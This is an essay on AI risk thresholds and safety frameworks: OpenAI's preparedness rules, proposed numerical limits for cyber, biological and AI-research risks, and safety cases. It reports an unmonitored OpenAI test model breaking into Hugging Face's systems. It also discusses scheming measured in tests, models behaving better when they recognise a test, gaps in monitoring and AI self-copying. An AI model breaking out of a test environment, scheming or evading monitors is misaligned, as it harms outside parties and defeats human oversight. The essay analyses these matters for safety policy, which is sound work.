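OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level. But OpenAI could only find out that Astra might be at that level by testing it, after much of its development was done. It then paused internal work on the model until stricter security was ready, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The pause was better than none, but a rule about development needs a safety margin so that it takes effect before the tests are conclusive.

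### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while trying to complete a task in an internal test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) confirms that this model was not Astra.

OpenAI's list of hazards included cyberattacks, but the required safeguards depended on the model's level and on what the company was doing with it. At High, safeguards had to be in place before deployment, which doesn't include internal testing. Only at Critical did they have to be in place during development. Astra was the first model rated Critical, so the model that broke in did not have that rating. Based on the rating alone, OpenAI could have followed its framework without being required to protect outsiders from this test.

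The list also described the hazard mainly as something people might do with a model. The framework named a model's abilities to undermine safeguards and to act alone for long periods as research topics, but set no threshold for either. Developers often remove a model's refusals to measure its full ability, so the model may have the fewest safeguards while they test whether it is dangerous. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

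OpenAI's list of hazards included cyber capability but addressed it at the wrong stage of a model's life, much as the Fukushima plant's list included a tsunami but assumed the wrong height. A numerical target would not necessarily have done better, because a limit on the probability of severe harm from released models would not have covered the test either.

In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby compared AI safety frameworks with the engineering of critical systems such as flight controls, and worried that the frameworks drew the system's boundaries too narrowly. In a reactor's safety case, the system includes the pumps, the power supply and the operators. In an AI safety case, it would include the model, the test environment, its network connections and whoever monitors the agents.

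Bloomfield and Rushby also argued that the frameworks give too little detail about which risks are tolerable, a criticism the scoring study later supported, and that the methods used to show a model is safe lack a theory that would justify confidence in its behaviour. Critical systems need confidence orders of magnitude higher than everyday ones, and they don't expect everyday methods of testing and review to provide it. The 3 ÷ *n* rule supports their view, and any result from testing these models would hold only for attackers who behave like the testers.

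The developers could fairly answer that nobody understands a large neural network as well as aircraft engineers understand their designs. That is a reason to claim less, but it doesn't weaken the point about boundaries. Blocking a test machine's internet access requires no understanding of the model, and it is the kind of simple guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend around learned components. Biological weapons are harder to guard against in this way, because a guard that can interpret users' requests must itself be a trained model.

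### Changes since the break-in

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting its framework. It had already paused some work and isolated its test environments more tightly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that a new monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead, according to Constantin.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards in three stages: research, internal use and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details for the research stage. Training takes place without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the instruction.

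These rules apply to a stage of work instead of a capability level, so they don't depend on OpenAI first rating the model correctly. They resemble the American order after Fukushima, which required portable pumps regardless of what had disabled the cooling. The 35-second requirement is measurable, but it limits only a delay, not how often the monitors miss something. If the 30-minute figure from August still applies, an agent could also act for half an hour before anyone knew there was something to stop.

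Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic raised its safety and security standards for its next generation of models and delayed the start of training from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

He also proposed a law requiring companies to assess the risks before they start training a new model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would check the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if they found the risk unacceptable. Companies would no longer make the final decision on whether their own safeguards suffice, but someone would still have to define "unacceptable".

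## Proposals for a numerical risk limit on advanced AI

A law could define "unacceptable" with a number, such as the highest permitted chance that an AI model contributes to a disaster in a given year. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call such a number a risk threshold. Their example limits how many percentage points an AI system may add to the chance that cybercriminals cause a certain amount of damage, but they leave both figures blank.

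Laws in California and New York suggest a limit on severity but set no maximum probability. They define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts, conducted when it was still unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

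A risk limit has the advantage of referring directly to the harm people want to avoid, whereas a capability threshold refers to something that may lead to harm. But nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, so Koessler and her co-authors recommend using the limit indirectly. A company would choose a risk limit, use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push the risk above it, and then make its decisions mainly by testing for those capabilities. Engineers derive a SIL for a shutdown valve from a limit on accidents in much the same way. A mistake in the risk model would put the capability threshold in the wrong place, but outsiders could at least look for the mistake.

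Whoever sets a limit on the increase in risk must also specify whose increase it covers. If each new model may add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, ten companies can together add about ten points while all complying. A limit on the total would avoid this, but someone would have to divide it among the companies, as a plant's owner divides a total among hazards.

The unit in which a limit is expressed matters just as much. According to an OECD article that is also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants in discussions around the AI Action Summit stressed how hard it would be to set AI limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. The airliner limit of one in a billion is per flight hour, and regulators know roughly how many hours airliners fly. If people sent an AI model a billion requests a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion requests would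 permit one catastrophe a day.

### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose common triggers for three risks, so that every company would have to strengthen its safeguards at the same point:

| Risk | Proposed trigger | Origin of the figure | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model completes a long simulated attack at least some of the time | No model did so before 2026 | Yes |
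| Biological weapons | The model doubles an attacker's chance of success | A warning level in Anthropic's trials | No |
| Automated AI research | AI progress runs at five times its trend for three months | OpenAI's and Anthropic's own thresholds | Yes |

They also calculate the harm a model could be expected to add through cyberattacks in a year. Their example uses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, and assumes that anyone can use it through the company's servers.

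1. They start from the harm without AI. An earlier estimate puts the cost of cybercrime worldwide at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.
2. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to sabotage on a national scale. The harm from each kind is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the damage per success. For ransomware against large companies, 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% chance of success and $4 million per success give $100 billion.
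3. They add the attempts that AI makes possible. For ransomware, they assume 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed. That adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.
4. They do the same for the other nine kinds and add up the results, which gives $67.9 billion a year.
5. They adjust the total for who can use the model.

The 60% comes from a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 6 of 10 runs. The adjustment in step 5 changes the total enormously:

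| Who can use the model | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone, with their own copy of the model | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through the servers, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a reference level of $1 billion a year. To get below that level, safeguards would have to cut the model's effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level when anyone can use the model. They stress that this is something for auditors to check, since they chose the adjustments for each kind of access themselves, without supporting measurements.

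The $1 billion figure comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident, but the calculation applies it to a year's total. Common crimes such as phishing and email fraud, which individually never approach a catastrophe, account for 73% of the $67.9 billion. The $1 billion limit is also only 0.2% of the assumed cost of cybercrime without AI. That cost might be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so nobody could tell from crime figures whether a model had stayed within the limit.

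The limit also does not separate dangerous models from safer ones. Under the same assumptions, a model that never completes the simulated attack still adds $49.9 billion a year, about 50 times the reference level. The total depends much more on the assumed number of extra phishing attempts than on the ability the test measures.

The calculation omits one effect that would raise the total and one that would lower it. It applies the 60% success rate only to the extra attempts. If existing ransomware gangs also used the model and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, that would add another $20 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler kinds of attack, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

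Anterola and colleagues accept that their inputs are illustrative, and they don't base the trigger on the dollar figures. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model could complete the whole simulated attack with a fixed amount of computation. The amount has to be fixed because models do better with more computation, and the tests haven't found a level where they stop improving. Further triggers would cover finding new software flaws and breaking into well-defended targets.

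A shared trigger would have made a difference in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and OpenAI applied the safeguards that its framework required. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, so the result triggered no requirements.

The statistical rule needs more work. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid acting on a fluke. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that requirement, so the rule doesn't protect against flukes. Missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than acting on a fluke. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs, and would then count as unable to do it.

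### Biological weapons and automated research

The same formula gives no usable number for biological weapons. Analysts can use police reports and insurance claims to correct a wrong estimate of cybercrime, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to observe how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people would die.

Anterola and colleagues therefore consider only the chance that an attack succeeds, which they break down by stage. Some stages mainly require information, which AI models supply well, and others require materials or laboratory skill. Suppose an attacker must pass four stages and has a 10% chance at each, so the overall chance of success is 1 in 10,000. A model that makes success at one stage certain raises this to 1 in 1,000, and the other three stages still stop most attempts. But an analyst who considers only one way through a stage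 will underestimate the danger if there are others. Two independent ways, each with a 10% chance of working, give the attacker a 19% chance of passing that stage.

Anterola and colleagues' trigger would apply if a model doubled the chance of success, mainly by helping with the practical stages. Experts would estimate the effect on each stage as a range, and many computer simulations would combine the ranges. The doubling would have to appear at the 90th percentile of the results. Nobody has published suitable estimates for the practical stages, so Anterola and colleagues describe what the trigger should look like without claiming that anyone could apply it today.

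The factor of two comes from Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps people write laboratory plans. Claude Opus 4 raised the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, so these differences may be due to chance. Doubling the score of a written plan is also very different from doubling the chance that an attack succeeds. A doubling could mean a rise from 1 in a million to 2 in a million or from 5% to 10%, so the trigger limits the relative increase in risk but not the expected harm.

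For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues replace expected harm with a limit on the speed of progress. Such research could make every other risk worse by producing new abilities faster than defenders can prepare for them, and it could make new models harder to understand and control. They consider it infeasible to model the ways this could cause harm because there is no precedent to learn from.

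Anterola and colleagues derive the limit from the companies' own thresholds. Anthropic's refers to progress at twice the normal rate, which over a year produces one extra year of progress. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months". If that means three months, it also produces one extra year, because 4 × ¼ = 1. They adopt the OpenAI version as a minimum that all the companies should be able to accept.

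The Epoch Capabilities Index measures AI progress by combining the results of many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, which is 2.7 times the rate of 16.4 between two earlier Claude models, but well short of five times.

Anyone can repeat this calculation, which is an advantage over a company's private judgement. But the rule misses long, moderate accelerations. A company whose models improved at four times the trend for two years would gain six extra years of progress without triggering it. The rule also compares only existing models, while Anthropic's own threshold includes progress that the company expects but hasn't yet observed.

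### Estimates without a failure record

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the method that engineers developed for reactors and spacecraft to estimate a much wider range of risks. Reactor analysts combine the failure rates of pumps and valves, but a neural network has no parts with known failure rates and may fail in ways that no analyst included in the event tree.

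Assessors instead go through the features of an AI system, such as its abilities, knowledge and tools, and ask what harm each could lead to. They trace the steps from each feature to the harm, including later effects on society. To assess whether a model could get into private data, for example, they list the possible routes and test which ones work.

The assessors then combine theory, test results and expert judgement to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Each estimate is a band, typically covering a factor of ten, because the evidence can't support a precise probability. They also record their assumptions, and a workbook combines the bands into a report card for whoever makes decisions about the system.

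Even a wide range of estimates can be enough for some decisions. Suppose assessors put the chance of an accident between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 a year, and the death toll between 1,000 and 10,000. The expected toll is then between 1 and 100 deaths a year. The system would fail a limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year and meet a limit of 1,000, but the assessors couldn't say whether it met a limit of 10.

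Bands help only if different assessors would choose similar ones. Anterola and colleagues describe a related method from December 2025 that deals with disagreement more directly. Experts estimate the chance of each step in an attack, then revise their estimates after seeing those of others. AI models simulate additional experts, and a simulation combines the estimated ranges. In the version for cyberattacks, human experts made and revised estimates for only one of nine scenarios. Simulated experts are much cheaper, but models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

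Two reasonable methods gave very different estimates of the ransomware attack's chance of success. The simulated attack gave 60%, while multiplying estimates for the separate steps, taken mostly from a ransomware scenario in that work, gave 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues present the discrepancy as an open question. In their calculation, using the lower figure would reduce the total from $67.9 billion to about $52 billion, still far above the $1 billion limit. If the limit were $60 billion, only the total based on the simulated attack would exceed it.

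### Who should choose the number

Khlaaf and Myers West object to the order in which this work proceeds. They argue that a society has to decide how much risk it will tolerate before assessors can say whether a system is safe enough. A company's safety framework can list tests and safeguards, but without a risk limit it can't show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They want elected representatives and regulators to set this limit with expert advice, and they argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over the decision.

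By that standard, the numbers in the 2026 proposal have little authority. Legislators chose the $1 billion figure, but for a different purpose. The fivefold acceleration comes from the companies' own policies, and Anterola and colleagues defend it by saying the companies have "implicitly accepted" it.

Even the choice of unit is a value judgement. Khlaaf and Myers West use a distinction that the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr drew between two ways of valuing harm. One treats a year of disability for one person as worse than a day of disability for each of 365 people. The other adds up expected harm, which makes the two cases equal. Starr associated purely additive decisions with autocratic government. In the cybercrime calculation, 100,000 frauds of $10,000 each count the same as one attack that does $1 billion of damage. Voters might reasonably want separate limits for small frauds and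 large attacks.

Khlaaf and Myers West are right that nobody can call a system safe enough without some idea of how safe is enough. But older industries didn't always settle the limit first. American regulators licensed reactors for years by checking them against a list of accidents, and required useful safeguards on that basis, before they adopted safety goals in 1986. The public also can't choose sensibly between limits of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million without a rough idea of what each would rule out, so somebody has to produce estimates before the debate, even if they are poor.

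Their argument is strongest for AI in weapons and critical infrastructure, the main subject of their paper. A function in a reactor or an aircraft usually has a risk limit already, and an AI component that takes over that function should have to meet it. They also reject average human performance as a substitute, because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably.

### Safety cases and three objections

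Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also want AI developers to learn from safety engineering, but they expect many of its quantitative methods to be hard to apply to frontier AI. Developers haven't agreed on which hazards a safety case should cover. They also have no industry standard like ISO 26262, from which carmakers can derive a requirement for each part of a system.

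They mainly criticize AI developers for treating the safety case as a document to write shortly before release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing only confirms part of that. Their example of a safety case covers two hazards: a model that helps with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that deceives its developers about its goals. For each hazard, the developer has to show what it did during development, at release and afterwards. This is close to a per-hazard allocation, but the example gives no probability for its main claim, that the system doesn't lead to catastrophe.

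Feakins and colleagues mention one measured reduction, reported by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. A training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction is about the minimum that SIL 1 requires of a safeguard. However, these percentages were measured in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better there than in use.

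They also point out that if risk is probability times severity, and human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible chance of it is an infinite risk. They propose using the British rule that a company must reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. That works only if someone assigns extinction a finite severity, because no cost is excessive when the benefit is infinite. A limit on the probability alone avoids the problem because it doesn't multiply probability by severity.

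Some also doubt that any number could mean much for such systems. An engineer who designs a sensor can state what it must measure, how often and how accurately. Nobody can write a similar specification for an AI that runs a company, because its value would lie in doing things its owners hadn't thought of. Some AI safety researchers conclude that high-reliability engineering can't work for such an AI until people understand it far better.

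A risk limit needs a definition of failure, such as an event that kills more than 50 people, but not a full specification. The harder problem is that the AI will meet situations that no test included. Suppose it fails in 1 of 10,000 test cases, but 1% of real situations are of a new kind in which it fails half the time. Its real failure rate is then about 1 in 200, which meets a limit of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 1,000, although the test results seemed to meet both. The objection therefore applies mainly to very low limits.

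Listing safeguards only partly avoids this problem. A filter trained on known kinds of dangerous request may miss a new kind, just as the model may mishandle it. Disconnecting a data centre from the network works in almost any situation, but only if somebody notices the danger in time and the AI hasn't already copied itself elsewhere.

The lack of a failure record is a more serious objection. Five years without an AI catastrophe would show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly probability is below 45%, so experience alone can't support even a modest limit on catastrophes. It can support limits on smaller and more frequent events, such as an AI agent trying to leave its test environment. About 3,000 representative runs without an attempt would support a limit of 1 in 1,000 per run. But linking that figure to the chance of a catastrophe requires a model like the ones above, which rely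 on guesses.

A list of safeguards has the same gap in its evidence. Without a record of failures, nobody knows how many catastrophes a monitor would prevent. The list is easier to enforce because an inspector can confirm that a company has installed the monitor, but it may give more reassurance than it should.

Because attackers can keep trying, a risk limit has to apply to a team's whole effort instead of a single request. If 20 teams with similar skills and budgets each spend a month trying to get dangerous help from the model and all fail, the chance of success for another such team is below about 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 teams. Testing can therefore support a modest bound, such as 14%, even against adaptive attackers, but the bound may stop being valid as soon as somebody publishes a new way past the safeguards.

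Attackers can also read a fixed list and look for whatever it leaves out. Regulators could reduce this weakness by requiring companies to keep hiring outside teams to attack their models, and to close each gap within a set time.
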